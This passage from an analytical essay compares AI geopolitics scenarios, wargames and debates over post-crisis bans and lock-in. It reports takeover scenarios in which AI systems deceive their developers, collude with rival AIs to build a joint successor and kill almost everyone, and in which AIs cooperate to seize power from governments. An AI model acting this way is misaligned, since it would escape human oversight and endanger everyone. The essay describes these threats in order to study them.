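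Both powers then try to win over other countries with investment, infrastructure and partnerships, and to lock them into using American or Chinese AGI. A country that runs its hospitals, tax offices and army on one side's systems can't easily change sides. Meanwhile both deploy drones, uncrewed ships and AI-driven cyberweapons, and their disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea continue. An unintended clash could start a war, though none breaks out in the scenario. Cooperation does suffer, because the rivals have little room to agree on how to handle accidents or unsafe systems. Pavel and colleagues suggest greater openness about AI development and unofficial talks between experts to lower the danger.

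This division depends heavily on what AGI costs. If AGI becomes cheap, the result is closer to "The Wild Frontier", in which companies, criminals and political radicals all have it, and governments on every side grow weaker. If America can keep everyone else more than a year behind, the result is "The New '90s", in which America decides who gets access. China gains a similar position in "Authoritarian Advantage", where AGI helps governments that monitor their citizens closely, while unemployment and disinformation weaken democracies.

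Pavel and colleagues present "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" as the outcome that many American policymakers hope for. In this world, America and Europe agree on common rules, share their markets and deny advanced chips to China and Russia. This coalition is also a hostile bloc, and it differs from "Cold War 2" mainly because its restrictions work. The RAND team does not consider how China would respond to being excluded, but in another of its eight worlds the same kind of exclusion brings China to the brink of war.

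CFG's "Arms race" scenario describes the split in more detail. In 2026 a fictional American company, FrontierAI, shows the government a model that finds unknown security flaws in widely used software. The president sets up a secret project with the three leading laboratories, and China merges its AI companies into a state consortium. In 2027 Chinese agents steal FrontierAI's models. America retaliates by banning European manufacturers from selling China any more chipmaking machines or spare parts, without warning the European Union first. When the president of the European Commission hints publicly at the secret American project, Washington threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their criticism.

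Europe's position differs between the scenarios. In one ending of "Arms race", it becomes a third bloc. In "Take-off", a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, Europe stops trusting America, adopts freely available Chinese models and moves closer to Beijing. In RAND's coalition of democracies, it remains allied with America. Similar technology is compatible with all of these alignments. Washington's treatment of its allies varies more than the technology does, but none of the three studies uses it as a main variable.

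### From rivalry to war

RAND's war scenario, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", applies the logic of preventive war to a case where one country leads in AI. China sees America pulling ahead while American export controls cut China off from the chips it needs. China's leaders fear economic strangulation and losing power, so they threaten to take Taiwan by force, and the confrontation could escalate out of control.

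Despite its title, the story contains no nuclear explosion and ends before any fighting begins. It also never explains how the war would end AI development, although the RAND team uses it as an example of development halting. Pavel and colleagues cite as precedents America's 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but these are weaker than they look because neither country had nuclear weapons. The RAND researchers recognise that China's nuclear arsenal and its place in world trade might restrain it, but add that this might not be enough if its leaders thought AGI would decide their country's future.

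In CFG's story, America attacks the power supply of China's main AI complex in February 2028 and delays its work by a month. China strikes back at the electricity grids around American data centres, but backup generators limit the damage. Chinese analysts now expect America to have superhuman AI before 2029, and perhaps the means to intercept nuclear missiles or disable them before launch. In July the Chinese president publicly proposes that both countries pause military AI, and links the offer to Taiwan. America refuses because neither side could verify that the other was complying.

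CFG tells a single story up to this point. In the ending called "Hot war", Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both sides have automated much of their command, so retaliatory strikes follow within seconds, and drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours. As the war turns against China, its president orders strikes on American data centres that support military operations. America hits data centres in mainland China and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. The story stops there, with an enormous war that has not yet become a catastrophe in the sense of hundreds of millions of deaths.

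In "Multipolar world", China blockades Taiwan instead of invading. America gives it 72 hours to withdraw, China threatens to use nuclear weapons, and the American president offers concessions. Each side pauses some military AI programmes. China lifts tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals, and America agrees not to add restrictions on AI hardware. Foreign auditors move into data centres and chip plants. The EU, which helps run the inspections, gets advanced AI of its own by arguing that it can't monitor technology it doesn't understand. Three blocs then settle into a tense peace with occasional crises.

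This pair of endings is useful because the history before them is identical, including the rivalry, the technology, the failed talks and a crisis over Taiwan. The only differences are that, in the ending without war, China chooses a blockade and America backs down. In the formula from the first section, AI has already had its effect on P(crisis), and P(war given crisis) depends on two leaders. CFG's account of its method explains that it originally planned only the war, and added the other ending after experts argued that governments might prefer cautious moves and a long standoff. Its original choice of war was therefore a judgement about how leaders behave, because the nine variables did not settle the outcome.

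*AI 2027* has a similar beginning. By mid-2026 China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and trails the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, by about six months. China brings its AI researchers together under state control at a huge nuclear power station. Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, and the intelligence services plan to steal OpenBrain's models. But neither of the scenario's two endings contains a war between America and China.

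In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that its own researchers suspect of working against them. The American and Chinese AI systems later arrange what looks like a peace treaty, build a joint successor that serves their own goals, and kill almost everyone. This ending shows that catastrophe can happen even if war is avoided, since humans lose control through the agreement that ends their governments' rivalry. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces the suspect system with models that people can understand and control, and America reaches a settlement with China.

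| Scenario | What triggers the split | Sides | Great-power war | AI escapes control | What holds back the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues: "Cold War 2" | Equal but costly AGI | America and China, each with dependent countries | Possible | No | Proposed: openness and expert talks |
| Pavel and colleagues: "Mushroom Cloud Computing" | American lead and denial of chips | America; China | Threatened | No | Perhaps nuclear deterrence and trade |
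| CFG: "Hot war" | Secret state projects, theft, sabotage | America and Taiwan; China | Yes | No | So far, fear of nuclear war |
| CFG: "Multipolar world" | The same | America; China; the EU | No | No | Concessions and outside auditors |
| CFG: "Loss of control" (an ending of "Take-off") | State-backed race between companies | America; China, with Europe moving closer to it | No | Yes | Some AI systems protect the surviving humans |
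| *AI 2027*: race | China's effort to catch up | America; China | No | Yes | Nothing |
| *AI 2027*: slowdown | The same | America; China | No | Only China's | A pause, then a settlement |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: "Hypercompetition" | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Rival AI powers | Possible | No | Proposed: arms control |

### The assumptions that decide the outcome

The studies disagree about whether war is more likely when one country leads in AI or when several are closely matched. In RAND's war scenario, one country leads. Cass-Beggs and da Mota link the danger of "hyperwar" to "Hypercompetition", in which two or more actors have superintelligence they can control. If only one actor has it, they warn of global tyranny. A hyperwar is a war that machines fight too fast for people to direct.

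Both can be right, because they describe different ways for a war to start. When one country leads, its rivals have a motive for preventive war. Two countries with equally powerful automated forces have no such motive, but a faulty warning could make those forces start fighting before anyone can intervene. The degree of concentration at a given moment therefore matters less than how each government expects it to change. In CFG's story, China catches up in June 2027 without attacking anyone. It invades a year later, when it has fallen behind again and expects never to catch up.

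Chip restrictions can keep AI concentrated in a few countries, which makes it harder for criminals and terrorists to obtain and, some of RAND's interviewees thought, easier to govern. But restrictions are most dangerous if they work well enough to leave a nuclear power permanently behind. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China's exclusion from advanced chips helps drive it towards war. If restrictions fail to hold back a rival's progress, Pavel and colleagues expect AGI to spread, which would probably avoid that war but bring other dangers.

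The speed of AI progress matters almost as much. In CFG's "Plateau", AI runs short of good training data, military planners conclude that it won't give America or China a decisive edge, and talk of an arms race fades. This is the most reassuring scenario in the set for relations between the two countries, but events have already diverged from it. Progress in the story flattens by late 2026, whereas real models were still improving that November. A plateau could still come later, but by then the two governments would have built their policies around the race.

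The writers also have to decide whether people stay in control of their machines. Cass-Beggs and da Mota connect hyperwar with superintelligence that people can control, and put uncontrollable superintelligence in a separate scenario, "Rogue ASI". RAND similarly separates its war from "The AGI Coup", in which AI systems cooperate to take power from governments. This separation makes the scenarios easier to discuss, but a real war could involve systems that neither side fully controlled. CFG's "Hot war" comes close to such a case. The rivals neglect safety and hand much of the fighting to machines, yet the machines obey them throughout. In CFG's "Take-off", similar neglect leads to an AI takeover. CFG gives no clear reason why hurried development produces obedient systems in one scenario but not in the other.

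### How far to trust the stories

Most of these writers know one another's work. CFG's outside experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland from *AI 2027*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, and Jeff Alstott of RAND. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Pavel and colleagues thank Alstott in their report and cite *AI 2027*. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both *AI 2027* and CFG.

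The plots show the borrowing, or at least the shared thinking. In both CFG's "Arms race" and *AI 2027*, Chinese spies hesitate to steal an American model because they expect to get only one chance and a better model may come along. In both CFG's "Loss of control" and the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems with conflicting goals settle their differences by building a joint successor. We should therefore count agreement between these studies as closer to one opinion than to several. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that AGI's effect on competition between America and China has had comparatively little rigorous attention.

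Exchanging drafts does help researchers catch each other's mistakes. CFG has a second ending to the arms race because outsiders objected to the first draft. Some plot elements recur because they reflect real conditions. Taiwan, for example, makes so many of the world's advanced chips that any careful writer would give it a large part. The writers also clearly did not copy everything, since the studies still reach different conclusions about war. This makes the disagreements between the studies more informative than the features they share.

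Detail is a more serious problem. CFG's path to "Hot war" has at least six main steps: a secret American project, a Chinese counterpart, the theft of the models, sabotage, a rejected pause and an invasion. If, purely for illustration, each step had a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Every further detail would lower that probability, yet readers tend to find a detailed story more believable. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely America and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although the combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, because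 a break with an invasion is only one of the ways a break could happen.

Defenders can reply that a scenario represents many similar ones. America and China might go to war over Taiwan without any theft of models, so some such war is more likely than CFG's exact sequence. Pavel and colleagues also quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who warned in 1962 that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". If governments ignore a danger because they can't picture it, a vivid story may correct that error. But it gives them no basis for deciding how far to revise their estimates, so a government that takes its probabilities from the most gripping scenario will probably overestimate that route and overlook duller ones.

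*AI 2027* defends its use of detail on the ground that others can later check who was right. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, published a shorter scenario in 2021 that foresaw models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports, though *AI 2027* acknowledges that it also got many things wrong. The prediction about export controls is the most relevant here because it concerns what a government would do. *AI 2027* also puts China about six months behind in mid-2026, which agrees with a recent estimate of the real gap. Neither success is much evidence about whether leaders would go to war, which is harder to predict than the growth of computing power because there are far fewer past cases to learn from.

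Another complaint is that only America and China shape events. RAND classifies outcomes only by whether America or its adversaries gain. In "Cold War 2" other countries are mostly markets and partners for the two powers to win over. CFG's Europe controls the machines needed to make advanced chips, but America dictates who may buy them and Europe only protests. This is hard to reconcile with the RAND team's observation that America needs its allies to deny chips to its adversaries, because it doesn't control the supply chain alone. If Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands refused to take part, the restrictions that set off events in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" might not hold.

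CFG gives smaller powers a larger role once the crisis begins. Britain and India try to get the rivals to negotiate in 2028, and in "Multipolar world" the EU and several neutral countries arrange the inspections that sustain the truce. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting sooner. If America and China won't cooperate now, they argue, other governments should prepare agreements that the two could join later. The larger roles for Europe and for countries like Canada come from European and Canadian organisations, which is probably not a coincidence, but the advice can be judged on its merits. In CFG's story America rejects the Chinese offer because nobody has a reliable way to check compliance, and countries outside the rivalry could start developing one before either side asks for it.

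## Scenarios and history: conservative regimes after a crisis

Most of the war scenarios end at or just before the war, so they leave out the political order that the survivors would build. One possibility is a conservative regime that forms after a war or an AI disaster kills many people and discredits the governments and companies that allowed it. Frightened voters or rulers accept emergency powers and bans, which stay in place after the danger recedes.

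A ban can outlast the crisis that prompted it. It creates inspectors, ministries and protected industries, and the people who work in them gain from keeping it. Ten years without a disaster don't settle whether the ban is needed, because supporters credit the ban and opponents conclude that the danger was never large. Keeping the ban is also safer for politicians, who would take the blame for a disaster that followed repeal but not for medicines that no one invented because of the ban.

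Restrictions of this kind differ in what they forbid and in who can end them.

| Outcome | What it restricts | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | One activity, until a date or a condition | The government that ordered it | Ukraine's ban on new nuclear reactors, 1990 to 1993 |
| Durable treaty regime | One activity, in many countries | Members, by leaving or renegotiating | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
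| Surveillance state | Whatever its rulers think dangerous | Its rulers, a revolt or a foreign power | East Germany |
| Lasting lock-in | Any attempt to change the order | In practice, nobody | None so far |

*What is lock-in* quotes a definition of lock-in that requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines it as the moment when there is a sharp drop in uncertainty about how an important feature of the future will turn out. Neither definition requires the result to be bad, so liberal democracy could be locked in too. Both concern the future, so a regime in its tenth year may look the same whether it will last a million years or collapse within a year.

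### The Corked Bottle

RAND's scenario "The Corked Bottle" begins with a large-scale AI malfunction that, for example, damages critical infrastructure. The shock leads countries, including America and China, to sign a treaty under which they restrict AGI development and let international monitors into their data centres. Pavel and colleagues compare these terms to those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

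Both governments then cheat by continuing to fund powerful AI, because the advantage could be so great, although the treaty slows their work considerably. Inspections are patchy, so each government looks for indirect signs of cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs or sudden changes in economic growth and infrastructure. Both also explore military uses, but they struggle to test the systems well enough to trust them and fear another accident. The story ends with them considering whether to break the treaty openly or to use systems just short of AGI in peacetime military operations.

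The treaty's restrictions keep AGI away from terrorists and criminals, though Pavel and colleagues assume that the warning comes early enough and that AGI remains expensive or difficult to build. Between the two great powers, the treaty creates a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for the moment but always close to collapse. RAND classes this as a world in which AGI development halts, but the two leading countries have only slowed down and hidden their work.

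The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is generous. That treaty let five nuclear powers keep their weapons and mainly restricted countries that had none, whereas the treaty in the scenario requires the leaders to restrain themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer match. It banned a class of weapons for everyone but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a huge secret programme, whose scale Western governments began to grasp only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

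A treaty that both sides break could make war more likely even as it makes accidents rarer. Rapid growth for innocent reasons would look like cheating. A government that discovered its rival's secret project late would also face a sudden shift in power that makes preventive war tempting. In this scenario, the danger that the treaty's limits collapse suddenly is far greater than the danger that they last forever.

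### How common such scenarios are

Few scenarios describe such a regime. "The Corked Bottle" is the only one of RAND's eight scenarios in which a disaster produces a restrictive international order. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* sketches thirteen catastrophes that begin with human decisions about AI, and in two of them fear of AI leads to a permanent regime.

In "Freedom in Security", Western countries set up an alliance called PLATO in 2035 to succeed NATO, after near misses with rogue AI and with people misusing AI. As the threat of mass terrorism grows, its members introduce temporary surveillance that becomes permanent. Persuasion software they built to counter propaganda also begins to distort their own decisions. In "Authoritarian Pivotal Act", a company secretly builds a superintelligence that obeys it. Fearing that competitors will do the same, the company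 disables the world's armies and founds a world government to prevent a dangerous AGI.

Neither regime follows a war between great powers. Martin's two war stories end in ruin, and one leaves a much smaller human population on a planet that may no longer be habitable. Neither study therefore includes the full sequence from great-power war to rigid order. Its absence is weak evidence that the sequence is unlikely, since the writers chose where to stop.

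Martin rates totalitarian outcomes as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, and considers war the bigger threat. The ratings are based on what Martin calls initial intuition and judgement. Martin puts a milder case, a stable world order that is not totalitarian but can't be improved, in a separate category and does not rate it. A regime that banned advanced computing for ever but otherwise let people live freely would probably belong in that category.

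### The argument for strict control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for strict control in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are technologies with good or mixed effects, but a black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

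He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy everything if they could.

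If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people. Some of them would not fear punishment, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that records them constantly while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at about $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

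Bostrom also imagines a danger from governments, in a world where whichever nuclear power strikes first can safely destroy its enemy. Surveillance of citizens does little to prevent such an attack, and he observes that strong control over populations may have made past wars bloodier. The remedy would be a global authority able to forbid the attack and enforce its decision. The argument for preventive war over AI also concerns a danger from governments, so it can support a treaty with real enforcement powers, but it gives little reason to make everyone wear a recording device.

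*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* notes that Bostrom presents all this as a hypothesis and leaves open whether it is true. He also leaves most of the arguments against surveillance and world government for others to weigh. In an early reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

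### The argument that control is the greater danger

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, thinks a world government could be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. In a post at Econlib (2008), he quotes his own book chapter on totalitarianism, which gives a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year. He particularly fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the reason for creating a world government, which then turns totalitarian.

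Caplan argues from history that countries which did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while those that waged total war on it often starved. The comparison supports caution about grand projects but fits AI badly, because a government that neglects poverty can change its policy later, whereas one that ignores a weapon that kills a billion people may not get a second chance. Caplan also cautions that anyone frightened by his chapter is taking him too seriously.

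The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who suffer under a world government can't move abroad to escape it. They also couldn't look at a neighbouring country to see whether a different policy works better. If a mistaken ban applied everywhere, people might never discover the mistake, because there would be no country without the ban whose hospitals and wages they could compare with their own.

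### What makes a regime last

Caplan described the mechanism in an earlier post at Econlib (2005). A totalitarian state survives only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. Isolation would keep future leaders loyal, but a state with freer rivals can't isolate them without falling dangerously behind. He concluded that the greatest dangers are political movement towards world government and technology that helps solve the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* similarly argues that, to last, a regime would have to gain control of much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

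AI could either strengthen or weaken the competition from outside. Suppose a bloc bans advanced AI and its economy grows by 1 per cent a year, while an economy of the same initial size outside the ban grows by 6 per cent. After fifty years, the outside economy is about eleven times as large. If it grew by 2 per cent, it would be only about 1.6 times as large. The more useful AI is, the harder it becomes to sustain a ban that leaves any country out. But if AI gives one state a decisive strategic advantage, that state may have no rivals left that could overtake it.

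AI also reduces the labour needed to monitor people, since software can read messages that secret police once had to open by hand. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on AI would at first need to monitor only large data centres, but that might not remain enough. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, it will need about 100 chips in ten years. Inspectors would then have to look inside ordinary offices and universities. In this way, a treaty regime could turn into a surveillance state without anybody planning it.

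The effect on succession could be even larger. Forethought argues that AGI could preserve a detailed record of a regime's values, with error correction to prevent losses, and could replace the human officials whose loyalties change. The regime could test its AI systems in simulated crises, reset them regularly to their original state, and take a majority vote among many copies. In another of their scenarios, Pavel and colleagues add that dictators struggle to get honest advice because their subordinates fear them, and that an AGI adviser might have no such fear.

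Forethought thinks that, with these tools, an institution that the world's main powers had set up and armed could pursue its goals for millions of years. It argues only that this is feasible, and says little about whether anyone would want it. Forethought also assumes that developers can give AGI the intended goals and keep them fixed. If they can't, the regime's own officials could cause a loss of control.

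A regime that banned AGI after a crisis and truly gave it up would lose most of the tools that could make its rule permanent, and would again depend on officials who grow old and disagree. The greater danger is that the rulers forbid AGI to everyone else and keep it for themselves. Even giving up AGI might not prevent permanent rule, because Forethought suspects that AI well below human ability in some areas might be enough to secure it.

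Even supporters of this argument are unsure how strong it is. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of its writer's own case for the importance of this century, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

### The order after 1815

More than twenty years of war followed the French Revolution. The victors restored kings, redrew borders and agreed to consult one another to prevent another upheaval. In 1819 a student murdered the conservative writer August von Kotzebue, and the German states responded with the Carlsbad Decrees, which censored the press, put universities under supervision and created a commission to investigate revolutionaries. The press law was set to expire after five years, but governments renewed it in 1824 and it remained in force until the revolutions of 1848.

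The restrictions lasted almost thirty years, roughly six times as long as the law originally set. But the wider order met none of the three conditions for permanence. Britain refused in 1820 to recognise a general right to crush revolutions abroad. Police had to read suspects' letters one at a time. In France, the relatively cautious Louis XVIII died in 1824, and his brother Charles X lost the throne in 1830 within days of trying to silence the press.

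The order also brought peace among the European great powers, which did not fight one another again until the Crimean War of the 1850s. It never tried to stop technology, and railways and factories spread under the same governments that censored newspapers. It is therefore a poor precedent for a ban on something that makes countries rich, though it is a good one for emergency powers that outlast an emergency.

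Tokugawa Japan is a more worrying case. After a century of civil wars, its rulers restricted foreign trade, travel and Christianity in the 1630s, and the system held for more than two hundred years under hereditary shoguns. So a conservative regime can survive many changes of leader if its institutions are strong. The Tokugawa system began to fail when American steam warships arrived in 1853, which supports Caplan's view that outside rivals matter.

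### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with his government's plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines. It would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. America, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

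The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first and would not give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union, which had been working on a bomb throughout the talks, tested one in August 1949.

Even the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not lead to strict international control of nuclear weapons, because the Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union while it was behind and let America keep its bombs for the time being and its knowledge permanently. This was a commitment problem, since Soviet leaders had no guarantee that America would disarm later. Chinese leaders might view an AI halt the same way if America proposed it while ahead.

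However, the malfunction in "The Corked Bottle" would show what an AI system can do to its owner, whereas Hiroshima showed what a bomb does to an enemy. A government has more reason to give up a weapon it can't trust, so it is more believable that both powers would sign an agreement, but no more believable that they would stop.

### The retreats from nuclear power

The nuclear disasters at Chernobyl in April 1986 and Fukushima in March 2011 led several countries to abandon or suspend nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, and the country closed its last reactors in 1990. A later government tried to revive the industry, but voters rejected it again three months after Fukushima. In 2002, Germany passed a law to phase out its reactors. It extended their lives in 2010, reversed that decision after Fukushima and closed the last three in 2023.

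Elsewhere the retreat was shorter. Ukraine, where the Chernobyl disaster happened, banned new reactors in 1990 and lifted the ban in 1993, when it was badly short of energy. It kept one of the undamaged reactors at Chernobyl running until 2000. Japan had 54 reactors before Fukushima and ran none of them for almost two years from September 2013, but had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. France and China went on using and building reactors throughout.

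These bans lasted anywhere from a few years to more than three decades, and countries that badly needed the electricity tended to reverse them. No treaty bound these countries, so none could defect. Italy could also buy electricity from France, much of it nuclear, so its own ban was less of a sacrifice than a worldwide ban would have been. Elected governments changed their minds, sometimes more than once, without becoming surveillance states. These cases are much weaker evidence about a ban on a technology that could decide a war.

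### Catastrophe or survivable pause

The case for a long halt is that humanity can still build AGI later, but can't recover from losing control of it or destroying itself in a race for it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for blocking the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other things instead.

The case against a long halt is that the losses could be enormous and hard to see. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced some of the reactors. Those deaths were not visibly linked to the phase-out. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could cause far larger hidden losses, and Bostrom himself classes permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

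An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that a thirty-year regime cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The risk over the whole period falls from 14 per cent to 3 per cent, a gain of 11 percentage points. If a permanent regime would be as bad as the catastrophe it prevents, the regime is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 per cent. If the yearly risk was only 0.1 per cent to begin with and falls to 0.02 per cent, the gain is 2.4 points, and a 5 per cent chance of permanence makes the regime a mistake. The calculation also ignores what happens after year thirty, and the regime will mostly have postponed the danger if the world is no better prepared when it ends.

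Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous the world would be without the regime, which is hard to judge right after a disaster. The regime's conduct would be easier to observe. It is more plausibly a pause if inspectors monitor only chips and data centres, researchers may keep working on how to control AI, and the enforcing governments accept the same limits as everyone else. If the authorities instead monitor people and keep the systems they forbid to others, the regime already has the means to become permanent.

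The Carlsbad press law had the obvious safeguard, an expiry date, but no one outside the governments that benefited from it could block its renewal.

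## Games with human players

A tabletop exercise is a game in which people play governments or companies and work through a scenario together. In a written scenario, the same writers decide what every government does, so if they give China's leaders a clever plan, they also decide whether America falls for it. In a game, when one player threatens a blockade, another has to decide how to respond without knowing whether the threat is serious. An opponent can also think of things that a player would not. Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them.

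Since the designers usually provide the rivalry or the crisis, these games can't show how often crises happen. They are more useful for studying whether a crisis turns into a war.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total.

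The players form four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything its members think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It may keep either decision secret. All teams make their choices before seeing the others'. The facilitator then works out all the results together, using judgement, dice and scores for each team's budget and diplomatic, military and cyber strength.

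In one turn, for example, the American team might propose a treaty and offer visas to AI researchers while the Chinese team secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research. The facilitator decides whether the theft succeeds and reports the result privately. Alphabet's players may not learn until much later that they have lost their lead.

AI research in the game has four levels. The highest is "radically transformative AI", which would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and some outcomes make everybody lose.

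A game usually had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or policy or were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in America and seven in other countries, none of them China. The remaining eight were fully remote.

The findings come from the three facilitators who ran the games. Each listed answers to questions such as which storylines kept recurring, and the three then grouped their answers in a session led by a colleague who had not run any games. To refresh their memories, they had forms they had filled in after 17 of the games.

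### How the races ended

Blocs formed along national lines. The Chinese government and its company usually acted as one team, and their players often sat together for most of the game without being told to. American companies generally sided with Washington but wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and they deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did.

The facilitators recall that in "quite a few games" the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing transformative AI. Their example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet. Other games ended in conventional fighting, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Because these outcomes differ so much, we can't tell from "quite a few" how many of the attacks would have counted as war.

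Several teams often reached transformative AI together on the last turn. This weakens the motive for preventive war but makes an accident more likely, because each team rolls separately for safety and the game ends badly if any system is unsafe. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe (an invented figure), three systems would all be safe only 51 per cent of the time.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build transformative AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator might ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. Discovery of the cheating could lead to cyberattacks or fighting in the final minutes of the game. Secret theft had a similar effect, because a team that stole the leader's research could suddenly catch up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such theft one of the most likely triggers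 of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

Taiwan came up often in the games but rarely decided the result. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized the island's chip factories by force, mainly to get computing power. This set American companies back considerably, but AI development continued. Taiwan is much more important in the written scenarios from RAND and CFG. This may be partly because people differ on what counts as decisive. A player focused on who builds transformative AI can treat an invasion as a chip supply problem, even though a real invasion could become a war between great powers.

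No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. This is striking because many of the players already worried about AI safety, and the selection of players should have favoured caution. In some games, however, the players agreed to pause earlier, when nobody was about to win and stopping seems to have been easier. Those games often ended better.

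### Why the facilitators became more worried

Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about direct military conflict over AI. They fear that a state about to lose the AI race will see its rival's deployment as a threat to its own existence and feel justified in attacking. They watched players act on this argument for preventive war.

They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. All three live in Britain or America and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, so they probably did not set out to reach this conclusion. They now think it is critical that the winner promise to leave both democratic and non-democratic governments in place. But they can't say what would make the winner keep that promise, which is the same commitment problem Patell and Guest tried to solve.

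The change in the facilitators' views is weak evidence about real governments. The facilitators helped design the game, decided many of its results on the spot and then interpreted what had happened. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their three recollections are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

### RAND's exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises test how well America's government could handle an AI crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and, in most versions, play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and then to a second development that usually makes it worse.

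Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, and that the players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. He says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six of these sessions. The players first learn from American intelligence that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

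Many players wanted to help American companies develop AI faster through investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data. Those most afraid of falling behind also recommended hindering China's progress or speeding up America's, while those more worried about AI safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China.

Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China, and some wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. This supports Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI can actually do. All the players received the same intelligence, so their disagreement came from their own assumptions.

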